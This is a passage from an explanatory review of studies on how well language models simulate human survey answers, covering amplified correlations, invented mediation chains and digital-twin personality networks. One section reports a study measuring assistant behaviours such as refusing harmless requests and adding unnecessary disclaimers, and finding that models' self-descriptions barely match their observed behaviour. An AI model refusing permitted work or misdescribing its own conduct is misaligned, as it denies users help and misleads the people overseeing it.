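A model that could use only similar wording should fail when related questions have different subjects. Ma and Powell (2025) tested this with political and social attitudes in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements. Agreement that the government should prioritize climate change correlated 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society. American politics would lead us to expect this correlation, though the meanings of "climate" and "gun" would not.

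For each pair of statements, Ma and Powell told GPT-4o how an unnamed person had answered one and asked it to predict the person's answer to the other. They did this for all five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and calculated the correlation between the supplied and predicted answers. Across all pairs, the correlation between these values and the human ones was 0.77. It was still 0.72 among pairs with dissimilar wording (a cosine below 0.20), so GPT-4o was using something besides similarity in wording.

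The human correlations ran from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle of that range, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. Making the best guess about one answer from another would produce much of this pattern even without an over-tidy theory of politics. Suppose that two attitudes correlate at 0.4, and that answers to both average 3 on the five-point scale and have the same spread. The best guesses for people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the first question are then 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8. Rounded to the available answers, they become 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which correlate at 0.89 with the answers supplied. Even a forecaster who knew the true relationship exactly would therefore produce a correlation more than twice as large.

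Ma and Powell also report that similar wording biased GPT-4o. It ranked the relation too high in 65 per cent of pairs whose human correlation was weaker than their wording would suggest, and too low in 71 per cent of pairs whose correlation was stronger. Some bias of this kind is plausible, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. Ma and Powell sorted the pairs by their human correlations, and any imperfect forecast will tend to be too high for the lowest values and too low for the highest.

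Word meaning doesn't explain the link between attitudes toward guns and climate, but folk theory might. Americans have a clear idea of what liberals and conservatives believe, and they often write about it. GPT-4o could have learned the link from people who expressed both opinions or from descriptions of such people. To tell which, researchers would need to test it on pairs of attitudes for which the popular stereotype is wrong.

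### Questions based on psychiatry and astrology

Astrology offers a theory of personality that is common in text and has no scientific support. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy used it in their 2026 study *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, published in *iScience*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli scientists*, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write one questionnaire from an astrology textbook and another from the section on personality disorders in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. For example, GPT-4 wrote the items "often suspects others' motives" and "finds it easy to trust people" from the passage on paranoid personality disorder. The researchers gave both questionnaires to 600 people, along with an established Big Five questionnaire.

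Researchers had GPT-4 predict the average answer to each item and the correlations between items before anyone had answered, so it could not have memorized the answers. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that the predicted averages correlated with the actual ones at 0.71 for the psychiatric items and 0.85 for the astrological items. The predicted correlations between items correlated with the actual ones at 0.74 and 0.69, respectively.

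Success with the astrological items doesn't support astrology. GPT-4 turned descriptions of star signs into statements about being stubborn or generous, which people can answer without knowing their sign. The averages may also be fairly easy to predict, since most people will say they are loyal and few will say they are cruel.

The correlations between items are more informative, because astrology implies which items should correlate. Astrologers divide the twelve signs into four elements (fire, earth, air and water), and signs of the same element are supposed to share a temperament. According to TechRadar, people's answers did not follow the elements but formed broader patterns that resembled established personality dimensions. If GPT-4 had simply applied the textbook theory, its predictions should have been poor. At 0.69, they were nearly as good as those for the psychiatric items, so it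 probably relied mostly on something else. It may still have used astrology a little, in which case it would have overestimated the correlations between items from the same element.

That result is some evidence against the idea that a model will adopt any theory it is given. But astrology also conflicts with the meanings of ordinary trait words and with the folk theory of which traits go together, and GPT-4 could have predicted the answers from either. Monsa suggests in The Jerusalem Post that language models may have learned the structure of human personality as a by-product of training. The study supports this only if "structure of personality" means the structure of people's answers to questionnaires.

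### When people's answers follow the meanings of words

Answers to different questionnaire items can correlate for at least two reasons. The things the items describe may occur together in people's lives, or people may give consistent answers to statements that mean similar things. A model can match the correlations in either case. If it does so by learning word meanings, its output will look like knowledge of human psychology, because people's answers also reflect those meanings.

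Xiangyu Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, calls this problem the semantic confound. Liu is promoting a different approach to measurement and criticizes this one forcefully, but gives a useful example. A widely used questionnaire about avoiding unpleasant feelings includes the item "I'm afraid of my feelings" and another about worrying that one's emotions will get out of control. Liu cites research in which scores on this questionnaire correlated strongly with scores on distress questionnaires, but only modestly with measures of what people did to avoid their feelings.

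A model that predicted the strong correlation with distress would agree with the human data, but it might have learned the correlation from reports by distressed people, from the popular belief that distressed people fear their emotions, or from the similar meanings of "afraid" and "worry". Correcting for unreliability would not show which, since people can follow the meanings of words very reliably, and another questionnaire with similar wording would not help either. A better test would be to ask the model how strongly the questionnaire scores correlate with avoidance in a laboratory task, where a prediction based on the wording would be too high.

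## Predicting nine questionnaires from one personality test

Liu and colleagues gave language models a real person's answers to one personality test and had them fill in nine other questionnaires as that person. Traits that correlate in people also correlated in the models' answers, but more strongly. Liu and colleagues call this structural amplification and think it happens because the models' answers lack the noise in human answers. However, an ordinary regression on the same people's data produces about as much amplification, so amplification alone is weak evidence about what the models have learned.

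### The amplification slope

The data came from 816 people in China who completed all ten questionnaires online during the Covid-19 pandemic. The personality test has 20 statements about the Big Five traits, such as "You have frequent mood swings", with five possible answers to each. The other nine questionnaires cover stress, anxiety, coping, resilience, self-compassion, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and outlook on the future.

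In each prompt, the model received one participant's answers to the 20 statements, with instructions to imagine being that person and answer another questionnaire. The seven models, all from 2025, included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. None received any participant's answers to the nine target questionnaires.

Liu and colleagues then compared two tables of correlations. Each cell of the human table holds the correlation between a Big Five trait and a target scale, such as neuroticism and perceived stress. The model's table uses the same Big Five scores but replaces people's answers on the target scales with the model's predictions. A straight line fitted to the matching cells gives

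model's correlation = a + k × human correlation.

The number k is the amplification slope. If a is zero and k is 1.42, a human correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.57 in the model, and one of −0.20 becomes −0.28.

For Gemini, the slope k was 1.42, and the line explained 92 per cent of the variation in the model's correlations (R² = 0.92). The slope was above 1 for every model. Gemini's slope was almost the same, at 1.41, when Liu and colleagues left out the Big Five and compared only the correlations among the target scales. Shuffling the 20 statements or asking one question at a time made no real difference.

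Similar wording doesn't explain the match. Liu and colleagues built a simple program that corrected for reverse-scored items and weighted each Big Five answer by how similar its statement was to the target item. The program's correlations had a slope of 0.99 against the human ones, but the fit was much looser (R² = 0.52).

### From scores to a character sketch

Some of the models write out their reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues had other language models read this reasoning and list the Big Five statements that each prediction relied on. They then compared the weights derived from these lists with those of a regression trained on the participants' actual answers.

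The two sets of weights correlated at 0.98 when added up by trait. The correlation for single statements was weaker, at 0.62 in the paper's first version and 0.21 in the published one. The models apparently reproduced the importance of neuroticism for stress, but not the relative importance of individual neuroticism statements.

A textbook account of the Big Five would lead to the same behaviour, because it treats the statements about a trait as roughly interchangeable signs of it. But the regression's weights for single statements are uncertain, because answers to statements about the same trait correlate and a slightly different sample could shift weight from one statement to another. The close match for traits is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares only five numbers at a time and most of the target questionnaires concern distress or ways of coping with it, for which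 most people would also have picked neuroticism.

In their written reasoning, the models often condense the scores into a character sketch. One sketch describes a person who is "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". To test how useful such sketches are for prediction, Liu and colleagues had five models predict from the scores, the sketch, or both. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual scores.

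| Model | Scores only | Sketch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.402 |
| GLM | 0.418 | 0.395 | 0.421 |
| Qwen | 0.432 | 0.399 | 0.435 |
| Claude | 0.442 | 0.403 | 0.445 |
| Gemini | 0.374 | 0.345 | 0.389 |

The sketch alone, a few phrases in everyday trait language, preserved between 91 and 96 per cent of the accuracy. This is better evidence than the models' stated reasoning, which may not be what produced their answers. A model that starts from "prone to worry" has to infer the rest from what it has learned about worriers in general, so a folk theory could influence its predictions.

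Adding the sketch to the scores improved the predictions by only 0.003 to 0.026. Liu and colleagues suggest that it helped because the sketch contains "emergent" information about how a person's traits interact. But the sketch came from the same 20 answers, so it can't contain anything about the person that they lack. More likely, it makes the same information easier for the model to use.

### Correcting for unreliable questionnaires

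The standard correction for random error, which *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* credits to papers by Spearman from 1904 and 1910, is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

An observed correlation of 0.42 between two scales with reliabilities of 0.70 becomes 0.42 / √(0.70 × 0.70), or 0.60.

Liu and colleagues found an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.75 for people and 0.87 for the models. When they corrected only the human correlations and refitted the line, the slopes for all the models clustered around 1. This is roughly what one would expect from the average human alpha. If the Big Five scales are about as reliable as the others, the correction strengthens a typical human correlation by a factor of 1.33, which reduces Gemini's slope from 1.42 to about 1.07.

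They also looked at cleaner human data, from the 309 participants who never answered unusually fast. In this group, the Big Five traits correlated more strongly with each other than in the full sample, with a slope of 1.08. Removing noise should strengthen the correlations, but this increase covers only about a fifth of the distance from 1 to 1.42. However, excluding hasty participants removes only some of the noise.

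The corrected slopes look like strong support for noise removal, but the correction is too generous to it. The model received each participant's Big Five answers with all their errors, and the comparison uses those same answers. A model could at best have removed the errors on the target scale. Even a model that somehow knew everyone's true stress level would therefore show a correlation of

observed correlation / √(reliability of the target scale),

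which is 0.50 in the example above, not 0.60. With an average reliability of 0.75, the slope would be about 1.15. That is a little over a third of Gemini's excess over 1.

The predictions are also far too inaccurate for the models to be recovering each participant's true scores. True scores on a scale with a reliability of 0.75 correlate at 0.87 with the observed scores, but no model in the table got above 0.45. The models might instead have general knowledge of how strongly traits are related once measurement error is removed.

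Overly strong correlations don't require unusually consistent respondents either. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) simulated American survey respondents from demographic and political descriptions. Opinions on unrelated issues correlated between 1.6 and 4.6 times as strongly as among real people. Yet two answers generated for the same simulated person typically agreed less often than a real person's answers to the same question on two occasions. In their main test, making the simulated people as consistent as real ones moved the correlations further from the human ones.

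### Why a regression amplifies too

Predicting from few facts also makes correlations too strong. If neuroticism correlates at 0.30 with perceived stress, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction of a person's stress is 0.30 times their neuroticism.

| Neuroticism | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stress | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

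The predictions correlate with neuroticism at exactly 1, and their variance is only 9 per cent of the variance in actual stress.

The effect is weaker when the forecaster knows more. Let r be the correlation between a trait and a target scale, and R the correlation between a regression's predictions and people's actual scores on that scale. An ordinary regression chooses its weights so that its errors are unrelated to every fact it uses. The predictions therefore vary together with the trait exactly as much as the actual scores do (they have the same covariance), but their own spread is only R times as large. It follows that

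correlation between trait and prediction = r / R.

With one trait, R equals r (ignoring its sign) and the result is 1 or −1. If predictions from 20 answers have an R of 0.70, a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43 and the slope is 1.43. A correlation of 0.42 becomes 0.60, the same value as in the example of correcting for unreliability. We would therefore expect a slope of about 1.4 both from a model that has learned noise-free relations and from a regression with no psychological theory.

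Adding random variation to each prediction, with the same spread as the regression's errors, restores the original correlation (see the *Ad-hoc solutions* section of Van Buuren's textbook). *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated answers to a Lithuanian employee survey, uses a statistical sampler of this general kind as one of its baselines.

Liu and colleagues' own data show how large the effect is. In a "noise injection" experiment, they added random numbers to the predictions of a linear regression. As they increased the noise, the regression's amplification slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. They interpret the fall as support for noise removal, but adding random numbers weakens correlations regardless of what made them strong. The starting slope is more informative, because the regression, which used only the participants' data, had a slope of 1.55, compared with 1.42 for Gemini.

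Among the five models in the table of predictions, slopes from the scores alone ranged from 1.38 for DeepSeek to 1.62 for Claude. Predicting from 20 answers could therefore account for all of the amplification in DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, nearly all of it in Qwen, and about 90% of it in Claude.

The language models had not been fitted to these participants' data, and they had to identify which traits matter for which scale. The program that used only wording also calculated its predictions from the 20 answers, but its slope was 0.99. It probably relied on the wrong statements too often, so its strong correlations were in the wrong cells. A high slope together with a close fit shows that a model is good at identifying which traits go together, but not whether it also overestimates how strongly they do.

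One way to find out would be to add noise to the regression's predictions until they were only as accurate as a given language model's, and then compare the slopes. If the language model's slope were still higher, the model would be exaggerating the relations more than limited information can explain.

### Higher slopes and better predictions

Liu and colleagues argue that amplification is useful because models with higher slopes predicted individuals better. Accuracy and slope were almost perfectly related across the models (R² = 0.95) and nearly as closely related across five models and three kinds of input (R² = 0.93).

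Random variation in the models' answers would produce this relation by itself. It weakens a model's correlations with the Big Five scores, which determine the slope, and its correlations with people's actual scores, which measure accuracy, by the same factor. Models that answer less erratically will therefore have both steeper slopes and higher accuracy, even if they all have the same picture of human psychology. The published numbers fit this explanation closely, since the slope divided by the accuracy stays between about 3.6 and 3.9 in all 15 conditions.

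*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that judging methods for filling in missing survey answers by accuracy alone favours those that are too deterministic. A researcher who chose among Liu and colleagues' five models this way would pick Claude, which had the highest slope.

### A follow-up with Taiwanese students

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 272 Taiwanese university students and seven questionnaires. They gave the models a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the answers to the other six, using each questionnaire as the input in turn. They tested 14 fairly small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The slope rose with size, from 0.52 for the smallest Qwen assistant to 1.53 for the largest. In a check with 50 students, the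 slope for the largest Qwen assistant was still 1.40 when they removed the questionnaires' names from the prompt.

They also corrected the human correlations for unreliability. The results for models with at least seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) depended heavily on which scales the analysis included.

| Scales included | Pairs of scales | Corrected slopes | Average |
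|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

The models' correlations seem weaker than the true ones when all 16 subscales are used, but about a quarter too strong when whole questionnaires are used. Hsu and colleagues prefer the higher figures because their Big Five test has only two statements per trait. For four of the five traits, its alpha was between 0.30 and 0.60, which probably understates its reliability. An alpha that is too low makes the corrected human correlations too strong, so the models' correlations look too weak.

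This objection to the low figures is reasonable, but the high figures also have problems. The strictest selection leaves only ten pairs of scales, and the analysis of whole questionnaires assigns a single reliability to a test that measures five different traits. Liu and colleagues' corrected slopes of about 1 may be sensitive to similar choices.

Even if the higher figures are right, a model could produce them without an exaggerated theory of personality. Hsu and colleagues simulated data with known true correlations and made predictions with ridge regression, which keeps its weights small. Against the true correlations, which contain no measurement error, the predictions had slopes of 1.17 to 1.43, generally higher for short and unreliable scales. The language models' corrected slopes, 1.19 to 1.39, fall inside this range. Hsu and colleagues designed the simulation as a control for a different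 analysis, in which they decoded the models' internal activations, so the similarity in size is only a rough guide.

Hsu and colleagues also found that the fitted lines did not pass through zero. For pairs of scales that are unrelated in people, the models tended to produce a slightly positive correlation, with a median of 0.10 across the 14 models. This is harder to explain by noise removal or limited information, because dividing a correlation of zero by the scales' reliabilities, or by R, still gives zero. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to agree with statements, to a degree that varies with the person they play, and that the reverse-scored items only partly cancel this. Such a tendency would be a response habit rather than a belief about people.

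Exaggeration of a specific relation would be stronger evidence that the models learned an idealized theory, and an exploratory analysis by Hsu and colleagues of scales whose meaning may depend on culture contains one possible example. The models strengthened the relations among these scales more than those among other scales, largely because of one pair, peace of mind and an independent view of oneself. A learned stereotype about how self-reliance relates to calm could have this effect. But Hsu and colleagues found the pair only after looking at the results, and they had no data on whether Taiwanese students, or anyone else, believe the two are so closely related.

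## Thirty-seven models answer a Lithuanian employee survey

The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues looked mainly at correlations between pairs of scales. Researchers often use questionnaires for more demanding purposes, such as testing whether one attitude affects another through a third. *Plausible but Not Valid* covers several such uses in an audit of 37 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and many whose weights anyone can download.

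The human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items in March and April 2020, around the country's first Covid lockdown. The items concern attitudes to change, engagement with work, job performance and involvement in workplace changes. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, one at a time, and answered all 68 items in Lithuanian as each person. A profile included facts such as age, education and whether the person was a manager, and the person's ratings of how intense and relevant recent changes at work had been.

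Such a profile contains much less information than the 20 personality answers in Liu and colleagues' study. In *Probable but Not Valid*, an October follow-up to their August audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) fitted a regression to the profiles and answers of the other 163 employees. Its forecasts of the 100 people's answers were only 1.0 per cent better than forecasts based only on how often the other employees gave each answer. Most of the consistency among a simulated employee's answers therefore has to come from the model.

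### Similar overall, but easy to tell apart

The audit's overall similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines answer frequencies, correlations between items, reliability, one mediation effect and differences between groups of employees. The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how the answers correlate, scored 0.82. It uses no language, and the researchers fitted it only to the other 163 employees. The 100 people's real answers scored 0.89.

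The 0.89 is inflated because those 100 people were part of the human sample used for scoring. In the follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everything against the 100 people alone. A different 100 employees averaged 0.79, while the best language model reached 0.84. At this sample size, we can't tell from the score whether the best models are less realistic than real people.

A more sensitive test is whether a program can learn to tell simulated employees from real ones. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a typical classifier given a random pair of one real and one simulated employee would pick out the real one 99 per cent of the time. It could not distinguish the copula's artificial employees from real ones.

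The models' answers varied less across the 68 items than a real employee's did, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19. People chose an end of the scale for 27 per cent of their answers, while the median of 47 text-generating models in the follow-up was 3 per cent.

The researchers also fitted a regression to each model's simulated employees, predicting performance from attitudes and engagement, and tested it on real employees they had set aside. An R² below zero in this test means that the predictions are worse than guessing the human average for everyone. A regression fitted to real employees reached an R² of 0.28, while those fitted to simulated employees averaged −0.14. The regressions from four models matched the human figure, but those from 20 models scored below zero.

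A model can have a negative R² even if it has the relations right, because R² also falls when its answers are too high or too low overall. The models' answers were about half a point lower than people's on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, however, clearly had the relations wrong. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75 in its simulated sample, compared with 0.37 in people.

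In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower on overall similarity than the release before the audit, and in five of those the drop was larger than chance would explain.

### From attitude to engagement to performance

Mediation analysis estimates how much of the relation between two things runs through a third. The Lithuanian survey was originally part of a master's thesis, which proposed that employees who welcome change are more engaged in their work, and that engaged employees perform better. One regression predicts engagement from attitude, and its coefficient is called a. Another predicts performance from attitude and engagement together, and b is the coefficient for engagement. With all scores measured in standard deviations, the result for the real employees was

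indirect effect = a × b = 0.42 × 0.39 ≈ 0.16.

An employee whose attitude is one standard deviation more positive would therefore perform 0.16 standard deviations better through engagement. The employees answered everything in one questionnaire, so the figure can't show that attitudes cause engagement or that engagement causes performance.

According to *Plausible but Not Valid*, 36 of the 37 models reproduced the direction of this chain, but most made it too strong. The median indirect effect was 0.42 for the models, compared with 0.16 in the human data. Measurement error in the human data explains little of this gap. Correcting the human correlations for the reliabilities of the three scales (0.92, 0.93 and 0.72) raises the human indirect effect only to about 0.21.

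Five models had indirect effects between 0.69 and 1.19. An effect of 1.19 is mathematically possible only if attitude and engagement correlate at 0.77 or more, so in that model's answers, welcoming change and being engaged at work were nearly the same thing.

### Indirect effects that the human data do not show

A model could reproduce this chain because it represents employees accurately, or because it links every favourable thing about an employee to every other. To test which, the researchers randomly drew seven other chains from those with no statistically significant indirect effect in the human data. They counted a chain as invented if its simulated effect was significant and larger than 0.10 in either direction.

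In the pooled answers of all 37 models, four of the seven chains met this test. The last column of the table gives the number of models that met it on their own.

| Chain | People | Models pooled | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedication to work → acting in favour of change → task performance | 0.040 | **0.126** | 10 |
| Favourable thoughts about change → favourable feelings about it → absorption in work | 0.092 | **0.218** | 20 |
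| Task performance → acting in favour of change → counterproductive behaviour | −0.017 | **−0.111** | 14 |
| Favourable thoughts about change → favourable feelings about it → task performance | 0.049 | **0.228** | 4 |
| Overall attitude to change → task performance → absorption in work | 0.015 | 0.075 | 17 |
| Favourable feelings about change → task performance → acting in favour of change | 0.011 | 0.061 | 5 |
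| Favourable feelings about change → counterproductive behaviour → acting in favour of change | −0.025 | −0.032 | 6 |

The median model invented two of the seven chains, and GPT-5.4-mini invented six. But GPT-5.4-mini came very close to the human figure for the original chain, so a researcher who checked only that published result would have trusted its simulated employees.

Calling these effects "invented" is slightly too strong. In all seven chains, the pooled effect has the same sign as the human estimate and is larger. A small real effect could still give a nonsignificant result among 263 people, and the human estimate of 0.092 is just below the threshold. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that the test doesn't show whether a simulated effect differs from the small human one.

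Pooling may also have created some of the effects. If one model gives employees higher ratings than another on every scale, combining their answers makes the scales correlate, even if they don't correlate within either model's answers. This could be why the largest pooled effect, 0.228, appears in only four models individually, although the individual models' samples of 100 are also less likely to give a significant result.

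### Learned theory or uniform answers

The chains in the table sound like sensible claims from a management textbook, so the models might have learned them from text. But a model could also produce them by strengthening every correlation in the data, without having learned any particular chain.

If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second scales in a chain, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are defined similarly, then

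indirect effect = r₁₂ × (r₂₃ − r₁₃ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

With r₁₂ at 0.30 and the other two correlations at 0.20, the indirect effect is about 0.05. In the follow-up, the average correlation between items was 0.36 for the median of the 47 text-generating models and 0.22 for people, a ratio of about 1.6. Multiplying all three correlations in the example by that ratio raises the indirect effect to about 0.11, enough to count as invented. An amplification slope above 1, like those in the previous section, could therefore turn weak real relations into false discoveries.

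A narrow spread of answers is not enough to cause this. The follow-up included 14 "decision models", a new type that gives a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. Two closely related ones, both named Decider, had an even narrower spread than GPT-5.4-mini but invented none of the seven chains. Decision models whose items correlated more strongly on average tended to invent more chains, with a correlation of about 0.5 across the 14 models, so stronger correlations between items probably contribute. They can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini's items correlated at 0.23 on average, almost the same as people's.

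The questionnaires' subscales were also harder to tell apart in the models' answers than in people's, and the removal of random error doesn't explain this. *Plausible but Not Valid* divides the average correlation between items from two different subscales by the average correlation between items from the same subscale, and counts the two subscales as distinct only if the ratio is no higher than 0.85. Removing random error should strengthen both averages by roughly the same factor, which would leave the ratio about the same. But the share of subscale pairs above 0.85 was 33 per cent in people and an average of 67 per cent in the models.

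The researchers suggest that a model may reduce the profile to a single idea, such as "hardworking", and answer every question to fit it. In the follow-up, the largest dimension accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in the median text-generating model's answers, compared with 28 per cent in people's.

Predicting from few facts could have a similar effect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used their profile regression to simulate employees. When they rounded its predictions to the nearest answer, its indirect effect for the original chain was about 0.31 away from the human value, compared with about 0.27 for the median text-generating model. When they used the most probable answer instead, the difference was only 0.01, so a single result of this kind can depend heavily on how predictions are converted into answers. The regression also reproduced the pattern of correlations between items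 much less well than the language models did (0.23 against a median of 0.73), so the language models must have used a good deal of information about which answers go together that was not in the profiles.

The best evidence for a learned belief comes from a single item, "I don't like changes". The researchers had 31 models answer it 20 times for each of 30 employees. The models' answers depended heavily on how relevant the employee had said the recent changes were, with an average correlation of −0.72, compared with only −0.14 among real employees. The models' answers apparently reflect a belief that people who find changes irrelevant also dislike change.

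Predicting from few facts could explain the high correlation but not the size of the differences between employees. A well-calibrated forecaster changes its guess only slightly when it learns a fact that is weakly related to an attitude. The reported correlations and standard deviations imply that the models' answers changed with relevance roughly three times as much as real employees' answers. Random error in people's answers to the item wouldn't explain this either, since it adds scatter without changing how the average answer depends on relevance.

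This looks like a real exaggeration, but the researchers presented the item as an illustration, and nobody has checked whether people share the belief. The researchers also did not ask the models to estimate the correlation directly, so the exaggeration may appear only in role-play.

Prompting did little to correct the correlations. In a test with six models, telling them to answer with the variability of a real person widened the spread of answers from 0.82 to 0.99, but the match with the human correlation pattern fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models three real employees' answers had almost no effect on either measure.

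A better test of whether models have learned theory would use chains that textbooks predict but that do not appear in large human samples. A model that only amplified weak relations would still show no effect for those chains.

### Changing one fact about an employee

Other results in *Plausible but Not Valid* are evidence against a general tendency of the models to exaggerate. The researchers changed one fact in a profile, such as manager to non-manager, and had the model answer the survey again. The table shows the average change across the 12 subscales, in standard deviations of the human scores, next to the difference between real employees in the same two groups.

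| Fact changed | Change in models | Difference in people |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or non-manager | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The models matched the direction of the human difference in more than 99 per cent of cases for both role and education. None of the gender differences among real employees was statistically significant, and the models introduced hardly any. If the models relied on crude stereotypes about men and women at work, their answers should have differed more by gender.

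The models behind these averages differed widely. Changing the role moved the answers of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 0.98 standard deviations and those of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 0.18. The human figure for education is uncertain because only 15 employees had secondary education.

The comparison may even overstate the models' accuracy. Real managers also differ from other employees in things such as education and years of experience, which may contribute to the difference of 0.46. The experiment changed only the role, so its effect should perhaps have been smaller than 0.46. Simulated employees also vary less than real ones, so a difference of the normal size explains more of the variation among them. This fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that recorded facts account for too much of models' simulated attitudes.

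### The personality networks of digital twins

The employee profiles contained little psychological information, so richer ones might have prevented some of these problems. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) varied how much information the models received about each person. In one study, four models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as each of about 2,000 Americans, given anything from demographic facts alone to nearly everything else the person had answered.

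Zhang and Ma then drew a network of the 44 items, linking two items if their answers were still correlated after accounting for all the others. Items about the same trait should form a cluster. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the five expected clusters appeared even when the model received only demographic facts. Age and income carry little information about which personality items belong together, so the model must have supplied the clusters itself. They could have come from textbook knowledge of the Big Five or from the wording of the items.

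More information, especially answers related to the Big Five, improved the predictions and brought the correlations between the traits and other questionnaires closer to the human ones. But for more than half of the items, how strongly the item was tied to its cluster still differed significantly from the human data, and the ties were often stronger in the digital twins. No model achieved full equivalence at any level of information, so predicting from few facts is unlikely to be the only cause of the differences.

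In a study of 702 people who answered a 60-item questionnaire, the answers did not fit the Big Five well. Items on agreeableness, openness and neuroticism mixed in the same clusters. This allowed a sharper comparison with the theory, because a model that applied the Big Five should have separated the traits more cleanly than people did. But Zhang and Ma report that the networks they estimated from the models' answers also mixed items from different traits. This is some evidence that the models don't fit every questionnaire to the Big Five. It doesn't show that they have learned how real people answer, since similar wording can also make items from different traits cluster together.

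### Models that answer as themselves

When language models describe themselves, their answers often lack the factor structure found in humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites work by Dorner, Peereboom, Wang and their colleagues in which the items on human questionnaires did not group as expected when models answered them. One possible reason is that traits such as neuroticism don't describe how language models differ from each other.

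Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each one 30 times. The answers formed five stable factors, including guardedness and verbosity. None correlated significantly with any Big Five trait after correction for multiple comparisons.

The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions were mostly uninformative about their behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. People could recognize the behaviour, since their ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people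 rated it as slightly more guarded. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, but this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models.

These results don't conflict with the Big Five clusters in Zhang and Ma's digital twins. In role-play, the answers vary mainly because the model plays different people, so the correlations reflect what it has learned about how people differ. In Contreras's study, the answers vary because they come from different models, which developers trained in different ways. A model's role-play can reproduce the fact that talkative people tend to be sociable even if talkative models are no more sociable than others.

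## Gambles and games in which models expect people to be too rational

When a question has a correct answer, it can be hard to tell whether a model is answering for a person or for itself. Asked which of two gambles someone will choose, a model can work out which gamble is better and give that as its prediction. The result looks like a belief that people are rational, whether or not the model has learned one. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, argue that models do make this assumption and that people make it too. (This is a different team from the one that studied nine questionnaires.)

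### Expected value and two departures from it

A coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of

0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500.

Someone who chose by expected value would take a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing over a certain $450, but would take a certain $550 over the toss. Most people would rather have a certain $500 than the toss. This preference can be rational, because a second $500 may be worth less to someone than the first. Economists therefore often use expected utility, a more permissive standard that allows for it.

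People also break the permissive standard, for instance by treating gains and losses differently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People who have just received $1,000 mostly prefer another $500 for certain to an even chance of another $1,000. People who have just received $2,000 mostly prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. But in both cases the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

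The other departure is that people give small probabilities too much weight. They tend to accept a gamble with a small chance of a gain and avoid one with a small chance of a loss, so the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes both departures.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues used human data from choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems that each offer a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback. They asked five models from 2024 to predict one person's choice, predict the percentage of people choosing each gamble, or make the choice themselves. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

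The table shows how the predictions of one person's choice correlated with people's actual choices and with expected value. Claude 3 Opus did only the step-by-step version.

| Model | People, at once | People, step by step | Expected value, at once | Expected value, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
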